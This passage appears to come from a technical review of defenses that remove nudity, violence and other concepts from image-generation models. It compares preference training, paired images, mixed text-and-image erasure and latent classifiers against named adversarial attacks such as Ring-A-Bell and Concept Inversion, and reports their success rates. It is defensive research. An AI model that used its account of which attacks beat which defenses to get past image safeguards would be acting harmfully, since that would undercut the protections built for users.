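The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in error. If the error rose by 0.002 on the safe image and by 0.005 on the unsafe one, the margin would again be 1.5 and the loss 0.20, even though the model had become worse at drawing the clothed woman. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) also describes Diffusion-DPO in relative terms, as improving denoising more for preferred images than for the others. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) describes a related difficulty, that the gradients for the two images are misaligned and vary between time steps.

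Matching the images only partly solves this problem. The woman and the forest appear in both images, so their effects on the loss largely cancel out. The loss therefore doesn't push the model to forget how to generate them, but it doesn't help preserve that ability either.

In theory, the penalty for drifting should protect this shared content. Park and colleagues found in early experiments that it was not enough, so they added an output-preserving term:

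$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T)\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DUO}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$$

Here x_T is pure noise and λ sets the strength of the term, which keeps the trained model's predictions on pure noise close to the original's. Park and colleagues restrict it to pure noise because, at lower noise levels, the latent still contains features of the unsafe picture, and holding the predictions fixed there would preserve the nudity along with everything else. (The paper's final formula has a second sign error here. As printed, it would reward the model for changing its output.)

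Without the term, pictures for everyday COCO captions became unrecognisable at low values of β. With it, the model still produced plausible pictures at the same β, and the defense success rate against the Ring-A-Bell attack stayed similar. The early sampling steps largely determine a picture's composition, which may explain why protecting a single noise level helps so much.

Park and colleagues train DUO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights, trains pairs of thin matrices, and adds each pair's product to one of the large weight matrices. They don't modify the cross-attention layers, in order to reduce dependence on the prompt, and the loss doesn't contain a prompt either. DUO's protection, like SafeGen's, therefore depends on a change learned without a prompt also affecting predictions made with one.

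### Strong results for nudity, weaker ones for violence

The main experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three attacks. For nudity, Park and colleagues used 95 prompts from Ring-A-Bell and 200 from SneakyPrompt, two attacks that don't need access to the model's weights. The third attack, Concept Inversion, which does need access, learns a text vector over 3,000 training steps on the protected model and then adds it to the front of sexual prompts from I2P.

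DUO reached a defense success rate of nearly 90% against all three. An image counted as a failure only if NudeNet detected exposed female breasts, genitals or an anus, a narrower definition than the one behind SafeGen's figures. At comparable levels of protection, DUO also changed the model's ordinary images less than the keyword-defined methods did, as measured by 1 − LPIPS. Repeating the training with four random seeds gave similar results. DUO again had the best balance of protection and preservation against UnlearnDiffAtk, a further attack with access to the weights.

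Against Concept Inversion, the protected model returned completely corrupted images, while against Ring-A-Bell it returned coherent ones. The corrupted images count as successful defenses, but they are not the clothed pictures that DUO trained on. Park and colleagues report that they found it hard to block Concept Inversion reliably unless the output was far from resembling a normal image. They recommend β = 500 against attackers without access to the weights and the more aggressive β = 250 against those with access.

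DUO's nudity training barely changed the quality of images generated from 30,000 COCO captions. The table compares DUO's FID with that of three keyword-defined methods: ESD, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and SPM. UCE edits the cross-attention weights with a direct formula, and SPM adds very small adapters.

| Model | FID after removing nudity | FID after removing violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 13.52 | 13.52 |
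| ESD | 14.07 | 16.87 |
| UCE | 13.95 | 14.04 |
| SPM | 14.05 | 13.53 |
| DUO, gentler setting | 13.65 (β = 500) | 13.37 (β = 1000) |
| DUO, stronger setting | 13.59 (β = 250) | 18.28 (β = 500) |

The preprint's CLIP score of 19.88 for DUO on nudity at β = 500 is almost certainly a misprint and shouldn't count as evidence for or against DUO. The original model scores 30.95, and DUO scores 30.84 at β = 250. The β = 500 setting is gentler, so it should change the model less. A score of 19.88 would also mean that the pictures had little to do with their captions, which is hard to reconcile with the good FID and the sample images in the paper.

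Violence was harder to remove because the concept covers too many different things for a single LoRA, so Park and colleagues divided it into blood, suffering, guns and horror. They made 64 pairs for each, trained four LoRAs and merged them. The unsafe prompts included "a man, bleeding" and "a man, with a gun", and the corresponding safe prompts included "a man, in comfort" and "a man, with peace".

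DUO blocked violence less completely than nudity, and image quality fell much faster. Lowering β from 1000 to 500 raised FID from 13.37 to 18.28, a worse score than ESD's. Park and colleagues attribute this to violence being more abstract and complex than nudity.

The pairs may also be part of the problem. Adding clothing changes a limited part of a picture, but turning a suffering man into one who is enjoying himself can change his face, his posture and the mood of the scene. The pair then shows less precisely what the model should forget. Three of the four sets also show a single man, which leaves out much of what people mean by violence, such as battles and bombings.

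The test for violence was also less exact. GPT-4o judged whether each image might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety, so an image with no violence could still fail.

Park and colleagues also applied DUO to Stable Diffusion 3, whose multimodal transformer has no separate cross-attention layers to leave out. They report that DUO removed nudity there too, and that FID improved slightly, from 21.83 to 21.26 at β = 500 and to 20.49 at β = 250. This is encouraging because SafeGen's approach has no direct equivalent in such a model.

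### AlignGuard puts the prompt back into the loss

Liu and colleagues apply the same kind of preference training to a much wider range of unsafe content. Their method, also called SafetyDPO, starts with 723 unsafe concepts in seven categories, including hate, self-harm and illegal activity. For each concept, a language model writes unsafe prompts, then rewrites each one to remove the unsafe part while changing as little else as possible. The image generator makes an image from each version. The researchers used 15,690 of the resulting 23,690 pairs for training.

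Rewriting the prompt is the approach that Park and colleagues rejected because it changes too much of the picture. Liu and colleagues accept looser matches in exchange for far more variety, and they keep the prompts in the loss. With x⁺ and x⁻ again standing for the safe and unsafe images, and p_safe and p_unsafe for their prompts, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^-, p_{\text{unsafe}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^-, p_{\text{safe}})$$

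Training on the unsafe prompt teaches the model to generate the safe image for it, but also to ignore part of the prompt. To counter this, the other loss term trains the model to generate the same image for the prompt that actually describes that image.

AlignGuard's loss therefore still depends on prompts, unlike DUO's. It depends on them less than ESD's does, because the safe image is preferred under both prompts. But the network makes every training prediction with one of these prompts, so its behaviour under very different wording depends on how well it generalises.

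AlignGuard seems to generalise fairly well. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cut the share of images that NudeNet or Q16 flagged from 0.51 to 0.07 on its test prompts and from 0.36 to 0.11 on I2P. Ring-A-Bell attacks raised the share to 0.67 for the original model but only to 0.12 for AlignGuard, compared with 0.43 for ESD-u. However, the attacks started from AlignGuard's own test prompts, which resemble its training prompts. The comparison with ESD-u is also uneven, because AlignGuard trained on the full set of prompts and images, while ESD-u and the other rival methods received only the seven category names. Liu and colleagues limited them to these names because they collapsed when given all 723 concepts.

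One of AlignGuard's experiments is directly relevant to choosing between mosaics and matched images. Liu and colleagues replaced the safe picture with a black image or with a warning sign placed over the unsafe one, imitating the refusals of language models. The flagged share was 0.21 with black images, 0.16 with warning signs and 0.07 with matched safe pictures. Black images also damaged ordinary output, raising FID on 3,000 COCO captions from 70.96 to 85.38. FID is much higher with so few images, so these values are not comparable with DUO's. Warning signs caused no such damage and gave slightly better FID and CLIP scores than matched pictures. The experiment therefore supports matched images mainly because they remove more unsafe content.

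Like Park and colleagues, Liu's team got better results by dividing the problem. They trained one LoRA for each of seven categories, then merged them by checking which LoRA most often responded most strongly at each unit in the network to a sample of 100 unsafe prompts. With the merged version, 4% to 9% of images were still flagged, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% for a single LoRA trained on all seven categories.

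The separate LoRAs also affected categories other than their own. The hate LoRA reduced the flagged share on sexual prompts from 0.54 to 0.11, while the LoRA for sexual content reduced it only to 0.16. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood in both violence and self-harm. Another possibility is that each LoRA partly learns to produce a tamer picture for any alarming prompt.

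### Closer pairs and a more careful starting point

Instruction-based image editors offer a way to make closer matches. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, generate nude images with Stable Diffusion and have an editor called RealEdit put clothes on the people in them. They discard pairs whose two images differ too much in structure, and train on 1,000 pairs. Their method, PAIR, doesn't use preference training. It modifies ESD's training target, using a prediction based on the safe picture where ESD uses the one for a blank prompt:

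$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_u, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_s, x_s, t) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_u, x_u, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_s, x_s, t)\,]$$

Here z_t is the noisy latent of the unsafe image, c_u and c_s are the unsafe and safe captions, and x_u and x_s are numerical summaries of the two images. IP-Adapter, a ready-made add-on, feeds these summaries into the cross-attention layers so that the frozen model can take an image as part of its prompt. The model being trained receives only the unsafe caption and the noisy latent, and learns to predict what the frozen model would have predicted with the safe image in its prompt. A further training round uses captions alone. PAIR therefore defines the concept partly with images but trains the model to respond to words.

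Its other contribution concerns which weights to change. Kim and colleagues observed that pictures lost more of their structure when training rotated the model's weight vectors further from their original directions. They therefore use DoRA, a variant of LoRA that handles the length and direction of each column of a weight matrix W₀ separately:

$$W' = m\,\frac{W_0 + BA}{\|W_0 + BA\|}$$

The vector m holds the lengths, and the thin matrices B and A change the directions. Normally, the product of B and A starts at zero, and training has to determine which directions matter.

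PAIR instead chooses the starting point using Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the loss, which indicates how sensitive the loss is to each weight. It calculates this separately for unsafe and safe images. Rows of the matrix where the unsafe value is large relative to the safe one receive a high importance I, and PAIR chooses B and A to minimise

$$\|\text{diag}(I)\,(W_0 - BA)\|^2$$

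The product BA then reproduces the parts of W₀ that matter more for unsafe images than for safe ones. PAIR subtracts this product from the frozen matrix so that the model's behaviour doesn't change at first. Training then mostly adjusts the parts that BA captured. The adjustable weights are 0.05% of the model.

On nudity prompts from I2P, PAIR reduced the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that the ImageGuard classifier flagged from 51% to 2.67%, compared with 8% for ESD. Ring-A-Bell attacks still succeeded 20% of the time against PAIR, compared with 67% against ESD and 8% against RECE, which also uses keywords to define what to remove. FID improved from 17.56 to 16.93, but the CLIP score fell from 26.48 to 25.10, the lowest of the methods compared. The comparison did not include DUO, so it is unclear whether PAIR's closer pairs give it an advantage over preference training.

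The ablations indicate how much the safe images contribute. Replacing ESD's blank target with the paired one lowered the flagged share from 6.33% to 2.67% with the Fisher-weighted start, and from 12% to 4.33% with ordinary LoRA. The same change helped much less when all the weights were retrained, lowering the share from 8% to 6.67%.

Kim and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the pairs, by using the same image twice or swapping the safe and unsafe ones. With half the pairs corrupted, the flagged share was 4.67%. With all of them corrupted, it was 11.33%, still far below the original 51%. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness and note that the captions also guide the training. But it also means that the captions can produce most of the reduction even when the images give wrong or useless information. Structural similarity to the original pictures rose from 75.11 to 78.12 when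 every pair was corrupted. An edited model can score well on this measure by leaving the nudity in place, so PAIR's small lead over ESD (75.11 to 74.61) is weak evidence of how precisely either one edits.

### Generators that build images piece by piece

Some image generators, such as LlamaGen, are autoregressive models rather than diffusion models. LlamaGen divides an image into a grid of tokens, each standing for a small patch, and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. The probability of a whole image is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the original DPO loss applies without the approximations that diffusion requires.

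Han, Gong and colleagues (2025) developed a version for these models called Visual Contrast Exploitation (*VCE*). They argue that DUO's edited pairs work for local changes, such as adding clothes, but not for an artist's style, which affects the whole picture. Their own pairs match in meaning but not in layout. To make a pair, the generator first draws an image containing the unwanted concept. A vision-language model then describes everything in the image, identifies the unwanted elements and writes a new caption without them. The generator draws the safe image from that caption.

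Ordinary DPO made the training collapse. Its loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, which makes the gradients vary wildly, so Han and colleagues divide by the number of tokens |x|:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|x^+|}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+\mid c')}{p_{\theta^*}(x^+\mid c')} - \frac{\beta}{|x^-|}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-\mid c')}{p_{\theta^*}(x^-\mid c')}\right)$$

The prompt c′ is the original prompt with some tokens deleted at random. If the deletion removes the word that names the concept, the model can learn only from the difference between the images. This is a compromise between DUO, whose loss contains no prompt, and AlignGuard, which always uses the full one.

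Deleting words had only a small effect in Han's own ablation, which measured how closely images still matched an erased artist's style. Lower scores are better. For Andy Warhol, plain DPO scored 25.14, deleting words lowered the score to 24.43, and averaging over tokens lowered it to 21.74. For Rembrandt, the scores were 21.34, 21.29 and 20.25. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging over tokens, which made training more stable. These tests used prompts that named the artist, so they may understate how much deleting words helps when the wording is indirect.

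Han and colleagues also tested whether the matching matters by replacing the safe images with ones generated from a blank prompt. When they erased Rembrandt's style, the blank-prompt images removed even more of it (18.38, compared with 20.25 for matched images), but pictures in other artists' styles matched their prompts less well (24.58 compared with 26.85). In one example, a prompt for a Rembrandt painting of a couple embracing no longer produced the couple. Matched images thus seem to help mainly by preserving the rest of the picture, as Park and colleagues intended, although AlignGuard's experiment found that they also improved removal.

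To test nudity, Han and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through LlamaGen. NudeNet found 269 nude body parts in the original model's images and 46 after training, a reduction of 82.9%. Causal Representation Editing, a rival method that changes the model's internal activations during generation, left 47, but 34 of these were exposed female breasts, compared with 5 for Han's method. On FLUX.1-dev, the same training reduced the count from 605 to 190, only slightly better than the 199 reached by the text-based EraseAnything.

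## Combining example images with words to isolate the concept

Matched pairs require a good safe version of every unsafe image. Another option is to use only unsafe images, and use words to specify which part of them the model should unlearn. The images should cover unsafe content that a keyword misses, while the words should keep the model from unlearning everything else in the picture.

The methods Co-Erasing and TICoE both combine words with images, but it is unclear whether they need the images. A larger and more varied set of words might work about as well.

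### The case for adding images

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built Co-Erasing on top of ESD in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, and gave several reasons for adding images to it. One is the familiar problem that innocent words can lead to nudity. In two of their examples, the words "rhodesian" and "birth" activated the explicit part of the picture.

They also collected nude pictures that models still produced after concept erasure, and used CLIP to compare them with the word "nudity" and with pictures generated from the prompt "a photo of nudity". The collected pictures were much more similar to the prompted pictures than to the word. This is weak evidence, because CLIP tends to place images closer to other images than to text, regardless of what the images show.

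Their remaining argument is that giving ESD more words soon stops helping and damages the model, but their own figures don't really support this. They erased nudity using different numbers of sex-related words, then attacked each model with adversarial prompts. The share of prompts that produced nudity fell from 76.05% with one word to 58.47% with four, 38.13% with seven and 29.66% with ten, while FID only rose from 17.29 to 17.83. Ten words are therefore a much stronger baseline than one, with little loss of image quality.

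### Two branches in training, one in use

Co-Erasing first has the original model generate 200 pictures of the unsafe concept, or 50 for a painter's style. This takes about three minutes on one graphics card. Each training step pairs one of these pictures, chosen at random, with the word for the concept.

CLIP's image encoder processes the picture, and a ready-made component of IP-Adapter, the add-on that PAIR also uses, converts the result into four vectors of the same length as the prompt vectors. Each cross-attention layer then does its usual calculation twice and adds the results:

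$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V + \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V'$$

The queries Q come from the half-finished picture in both branches. The keys K and values V come from the word, while K′ and V′ come from the example image.

On its own, the image branch would also tell the model to unlearn the background. A picture generated from "a photo of church", for instance, usually contains trees. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore add a step called text-guided refinement, which is another attention calculation:

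$$c_{\text{image}} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_r K_r^\top}{\sqrt{d_r}}\right)V_r$$

Q_r comes from the image encoder, and K_r and V_r come from the text encoder's output for the word. In the paper's visualisations, the word "church" directs attention to the cross and the Gothic windows and away from the trees.

Attention outputs a weighted average of the values. If the formula is accurate, the values here are all text vectors, and the picture only determines their weights. This would explain why the trees do little harm, since the vectors for "church" contain little about trees. But it would also mean that the "image" branch can only pass on information that the text encoder already supplies for that word, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's aim of bypassing the gap between text and images.

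The erasing target is ESD's, with both kinds of input in place of the word alone:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{text}}, c_{\text{image}}, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_{\text{text}}, c_{\text{image}}, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\,]$$

Training updates all the weights of the U-Net. The developers then discard the image branch, so the finished model has the same structure as the original and takes only text. As with SafeGen and DUO, the protection must therefore work under conditions that differ from training, because the model learned it with both branches active but now uses only the text branch.

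### What the images add to Co-Erasing

The main nudity experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the share of test prompts for which NudeNet still found nudity, before and after UnlearnDiffAtk modified the prompts. FID is calculated using 10,000 COCO captions.

| What defines the concept | Ordinary prompts | After the attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word (ESD) | 20.42% | 76.05% | 17.29 |
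| Ten words | 3.39% | 29.66% | 17.83 |
| One word and unrefined images | 4.30% | 32.60% | 22.98 |
| Refined images, without the text branch | 4.24% | 27.12% | 24.56 |
| One word and refined images (Co-Erasing) | 0.85% | 16.96% | 18.77 |
| Co-Erasing with real photographs | 14.40% | 33.90% | 23.89 |

Co-Erasing has the lowest rates in the table, and its FID is much better than that of the other versions with images. An attack that learns new text vectors succeeded against Co-Erasing 19.33% of the time, compared with 74.58% for ESD and 39.44% for AdvUnlearn, which defines the concept by a keyword and trains against altered versions of that keyword.

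Text alone can provide most of the improvement over ESD. Ten words without any images did slightly better than one word with unrefined images, and worsened FID far less. Li, Xu and colleagues, however, conclude that images are critical, based on the drop from 76.05% to 32.60%.

The one-word result may not be comparable with the others, because its figures seem to come from a different set of prompts, possibly from the earlier benchmark whose set-up the team followed. Its percentages match whole numbers of prompts out of 142 (29 and 108), while those for ten words (4 and 35) and Co-Erasing (1 and 20) match whole numbers out of 118. The fairer comparison is between ten words, where 35 of 118 attacks succeeded, and Co-Erasing, where 20 did. Co-Erasing still does better, but by much less than in the comparison with ESD. The paper doesn't test ten words together with images.

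Results for other concepts are better evidence that images have an effect of their own. The team erased Van Gogh's style, parachutes, churches and tench (a kind of fish) using unrefined images and no text branch, so the word had no direct role in training. Attacks succeeded between 2% and 30% of the time, compared with 32% to 60% when only the word defined the concept. Image quality suffered badly, with FID between 28 and 34. Adding the word and refinement brought FID back to between 17 and 21 and lowered the attack success rate to between 2% and 8%.

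Adding images also helped two methods besides ESD. The number of exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts fell from 125 to 22 for Safe Latent Diffusion and from 36 to 9 for MACE, which edits cross-attention. FID rose by about one point for Safe Latent Diffusion and stayed the same for MACE. The exact counts are not very reliable, since the paper lists 67 exposed female breasts for ESD in one table and 27 in another, but Co-Erasing reduced the number sharply in both tables.

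Real pornographic photographs worked much worse as example images than the model's own pictures. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the photographs and what the model has learned about nudity. The best examples therefore show only what the model draws when someone types "a photo of nudity". The same limitation affected objects. Parts of an erased object sometimes still appeared, and the team suggests that the example images lacked those parts.

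### TICoE blends many phrasings

Example images of guns can also teach the model to avoid objects shaped like guns. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that erasing guns with Co-Erasing lowered a preservation score for cameras to 39.68%, compared with 92.54% for the original model and 68.25% for ESD. The paper's own method, TICoE (text-image collaborative erasing), scored 92.06%. It changes both inputs to ESD's training, the word and the noisy image the network trains on.

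For the text, GPT-5 writes a bank of phrases for the concept, such as "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower". The text encoder converts each phrase into an embedding e_i. At every training step, TICoE draws random weights and averages the embeddings:

$$e_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of positive numbers that add up to one. A setting τ controls how evenly they are spread. With the formula in the main paper, a higher τ concentrates the weight on fewer phrases. The supplement describes this correctly, but the main paper has it backwards. TICoE can also add a little random noise to the average.

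The paper calls the set of all such averages a "continuous convex concept manifold". "Convex" means that every average lies between the original phrases. The mathematics does not ensure that a point halfway between two meaningful embeddings is itself meaningful, although Li, Xiong and colleagues argue that convexity guarantees a sensible blend of meanings. Training also never moves far outside the region that the phrases enclose, so it does not directly cover unusual requests whose embeddings lie elsewhere.

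For the images, TICoE again uses 200 pictures that the original model generated. It encodes one as a latent z, adds noise, and makes copies at 75% and 50% of the original height and width. A small transformer processes all three versions together, so that fine details and the overall layout can inform each other. TICoE keeps the part of the output that corresponds to the full-size latent, t′, and adds it to the original:

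$$z_{\text{fused}} = z + \lambda\, t'$$

Li, Xiong and colleagues call this "hierarchical visual representation learning". The picture does not enter through cross-attention, as it does in Co-Erasing. It becomes the noisy latent that the U-Net has to denoise. The loss is then ESD's with both substitutions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{fused}}, t, e_c) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_{\text{fused}}, t) - \gamma\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_{\text{fused}}, t, e_c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_{\text{fused}}, t)\,]\Big)\right\|^2$$

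The blended text determines which requests the model learns to refuse, and the fused latent determines which images it trains on. The loss has no term for harmless content, even though the paper's problem statement requires harmless prompts to keep working as before. Any protection for cameras therefore has to come indirectly, from the choice of text and images.

The transformer and the U-Net learn together from this one loss, which creates another possible problem. At the start of training the two U-Nets are identical, and the expression inside the norm simplifies to

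$$(1+\gamma)\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_{\text{fused}}, t, e_c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_{\text{fused}}, t)\,]$$

The transformer could lower the loss without teaching the U-Net to erase anything, by producing latents on which the prompt has little effect. The results suggest that this doesn't prevent erasure in practice, but the paper doesn't examine it.

### Testing TICoE's two parts

After guns were erased from Stable Diffusion 1.5, no ordinary test prompt produced a gun. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeded on 2% of prompts, compared with 10% against Co-Erasing and 20% against ESD.

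Nudity was much harder to remove. According to the supplement to *Beyond Text Prompts*, 8% of ordinary prompts and 42% of attacks still produced nudity with TICoE, compared with 18% and 56% for Co-Erasing. These rates are far higher than those Co-Erasing's developers report, but the test used a broader definition of nudity, which included exposed feet, armpits and bellies, and a lower confidence threshold for NudeNet detections.

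The ablation, again on guns, suggests that the text contributes more than the images. Without the blended phrases, the attack rate rose from 2% to 38%. Without the hierarchical visual part it rose to 16%. The visual part therefore seems to help, but there are several reasons to be cautious:

- The paper also refers to the version without the visual part as "No Multi-Scale". It may still have trained on the example images at a single scale, in which case no version in the ablation leaves out images altogether.
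- A version with two scales instead of three had an attack rate of 26%, which is worse than the version without the visual part.
- The rate was 12% with 20 phrases, 20% with 40 and 22% with 50. The full version presumably used about 30, and it is hard to see why ten more phrases would raise the rate tenfold.
- All the rates in the ablation are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 test prompts. If so, the difference between 2% and 16% is seven prompts.

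The ablation also leaves out the preservation score, although the main purpose of the visual part is to protect similar objects. The supplement provides some indirect evidence that the visual part affects preservation. The score fell from 92.1% to 74.6% with 100 example images instead of 200, and to 71.4% when λ, the weight of the transformer's output, was halved. Doubling λ also lowered the score, to 79.4%, so the 92.1% score depends on careful tuning.

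### Using more varied words instead of images

Pham and colleagues broaden the text and use no images. Their method, Diversified Unlearning, adds a context c to both the concept and its harmless substitute. To erase Barack Obama, for example, it trains the model to respond to "Barack Obama waving" as the original model responds to "a man waving":

$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c + c_e, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c + c_a, t)\right\|^2$$

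Here c_e is the concept and c_a is the substitute. The waving is the same on both sides, so the loss doesn't train the model to forget it. This applies the idea of a matched pair of images to prompts. For nudity, the 20 prompts are simple phrases such as "nudity man" and "nudity portrait".

With UCE, adding contexts erased those contexts as well, so Pham and colleagues instead mix the concept's embedding with those of related phrases, keeping 99.9% of the original.

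They applied the idea to five methods that define a concept by keywords, including the newer AGE and ACE, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet found in images generated from the I2P prompts, and how strongly images resembled Mario when the prompt described him without naming him. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Body parts, one keyword | Body parts, varied text | Unnamed Mario, one keyword | Unnamed Mario, varied text |
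|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 377 | 212 | 48.50 | 59.13 |
| UCE | 253 | 196 | 77.25 | 84.63 |
| Bui and colleagues' method | 355 | 172 | 38.13 | 33.75 |
| AGE | 300 | 244 | 15.38 | 9.38 |
| ACE | 39 | 49 | 1.38 | 5.25 |

Varied text reduced nudity for every method except ACE, which had little left to remove. It helped much less when prompts avoided the concept's name. Three of the five methods became worse at blocking Mario in such prompts, even though ESD's score across all the Mario prompts improved from 16.25 to 13.50. All the training prompts contained the name, so images should have an advantage on requests that omit it. Neither the Co-Erasing paper nor the TICoE paper includes an equivalent test.

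On adversarial prompts for nudity, varied text and images produced similar improvements. Across three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts, varied text reduced the attack's success rate against ESD from 61–66% to 22–37%. Co-Erasing, which uses images, reduced it from 42–52% to 18–22%. The two teams' versions of ESD had different success rates to begin with, so these figures don't show which approach is better. But varied text alone can roughly halve the attack's success rate.

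The nudity experiments may be confounded. Pham and colleagues retrained the cross-attention layers in their versions, while earlier work on nudity usually retrains the other layers, so the comparison may involve a change of layers as well as of text. If retraining cross-attention works as poorly here as it did for ESD, the results understate how well varied text works.

The gain also doesn't require many prompts. When the team erased the actor Henry Cavill with ESD, his resemblance score fell from 8.20 with one prompt to 0.35 with five varied prompts and 0.05 with twenty. Very detailed prompts removed less than moderately detailed ones, probably because the name has less influence on a crowded scene.

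In another test, Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities with UCE and mixed the names' embeddings with random noise instead of related phrases. The resemblance score was 2.85 with noise, 2.83 with related phrases and 4.48 with neither. Noise also preserved other celebrities better. At least for this method, varying the embedding helped even when the variation had no meaning.

Co-Erasing's image branch gives the network a slightly different input at every training step, and some of the method's benefit might come from that variation rather than from the pictures' content. Putting random vectors in the image branch would test this, but the paper doesn't include that experiment. The content must have some effect, though, because replacing the generated images with real photographs doubled the attack rate.

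### Words and images in the same experiment

The supplement to *Beyond Text Prompts* comes closest to separating the two influences. It repeats the gun experiment with every method using TICoE's bank of phrases. Co-Erasing is essentially ESD with images, so the results allow a comparison of all four combinations. The figures are success rates for UnlearnDiffAtk.

| | One word | Bank of phrases |
|---|---|---|
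| Text only (ESD) | 20% | 20% |
| Text and images (Co-Erasing) | 10% | 8% |

The extra phrases made almost no difference, while the images cut the rate by half or more. This is the best evidence in the three papers that images can contribute something that extra wording does not. But it covers only one concept, and if the test used about 50 prompts, the images made the difference on five or six of them. Co-Erasing may also have retrained more of the U-Net than ESD did, and the supplement doesn't explain how methods designed for one word were adapted to use a whole bank.

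The result for guns also differs from the result for nudity, where going from one word to ten appeared to cut ESD's attack rate by more than half. Nudity has many everyday synonyms that a single word doesn't cover, which may be why extra words help more for nudity. None of the three papers tests all four combinations on nudity.

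## Classifiers that read the image while it is being formed

The methods described so far retrain the generator on a limited set of examples and rely on the training generalising to prompts it did not cover. A classifier can instead check the partly formed image that a particular prompt is producing. Nudity has to appear in the latent before it can appear in the finished image, whatever words the user chose, so a classifier that recognises it there can stop the process or steer it away from nudity.

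### Seeing through the noise

A classifier can learn to read noisy latents by training on them. The training program adds noise to the latent of a labelled image, as in the generator's own training. The classifier receives the noisy latent z_t and the time step t and learns to predict the label.

It needs t because the same pattern means different things at different noise levels. Late in sampling, a patch of skin-coloured values is probably skin, but early on it could easily be chance. The correct answer for a noisy latent is an average over all the clean latents z₀ that could lie behind it:

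$$p(\text{unsafe}\mid z_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(\text{unsafe}\mid z_0)\;\big|\;z_t\,\big]$$

Early in denoising, the latent is equally consistent with many safe and unsafe images. A good classifier's predicted probability that the image is unsafe should therefore start near the overall share of unsafe images and move toward 0 or 1 only as the noise clears. Without the timestep t as an input, the classifier would first have to estimate the latent's noise level.

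The alternative is to remove all the noise in one go. The generator has already predicted the noise at each step, so a rough estimate of the final latent takes only simple arithmetic:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t}$$

Here α_t and σ_t are the amounts of image and noise in z_t. Once the decoder has turned this estimate into pixels, a classifier trained on clean pictures can read it. This shortcut introduces an error because it scores the average of the possible pictures instead of averaging their scores. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this error is at most the spread of the possible pictures multiplied by how sharply the score can change. The limit shrinks as sampling proceeds because the spread narrows, but early estimates are blurry and a classifier may misclassify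 them.

### From a score to a different picture

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021 as a way to make a generator produce a chosen class of image. For safety, the chosen class is "safe". Bayes' rule splits the direction in which the latent should move into two parts:

$$\nabla_{z_t}\log p(z_t\mid c,\text{safe}) = \nabla_{z_t}\log p(z_t\mid c) + \nabla_{z_t}\log p(\text{safe}\mid z_t, c)$$

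The generator already supplies the first part, since its noise prediction is that gradient multiplied by −σ_t. The second part comes from the classifier. For each number in the latent, its gradient indicates whether a small increase would make the picture look safer or less safe. With a guidance strength s, and φ for the classifier's weights, the new noise prediction is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p_\phi(\text{safe}\mid z_t, t)$$

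Suppose a developer sets s = 5 and applies guidance only when the unsafe probability exceeds 0.5. At a step where σ_t is 0.8, the classifier gives a probability of 0.7, so guidance switches on. At one point in the latent, the generator predicts noise of 0.40 and the classifier's gradient is 0.05, meaning that a higher value there would look safer. The new prediction is

$$0.40 - 5 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.20$$

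The sampler now subtracts less noise at that point, so the value ends up higher, as intended. If the unsafe probability had been 0.4, the prediction would have stayed at 0.40. With s = 20 it would have been −0.40, and the classifier would have outweighed the generator. Too much classifier influence produces an image that the classifier rates as safe but that no longer looks like a photograph of anything.

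### Stopping the picture halfway

The safest way to avoid ruining a picture is not to steer its generation. Many services run a classifier on the finished image and withhold it if necessary, and Stable Diffusion comes with a CLIP-based filter of this kind for sexual content. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) moves the check to about halfway through generation. It also has components that screen and alter the prompt's vectors, and its latent detector examines every request that gets past them.

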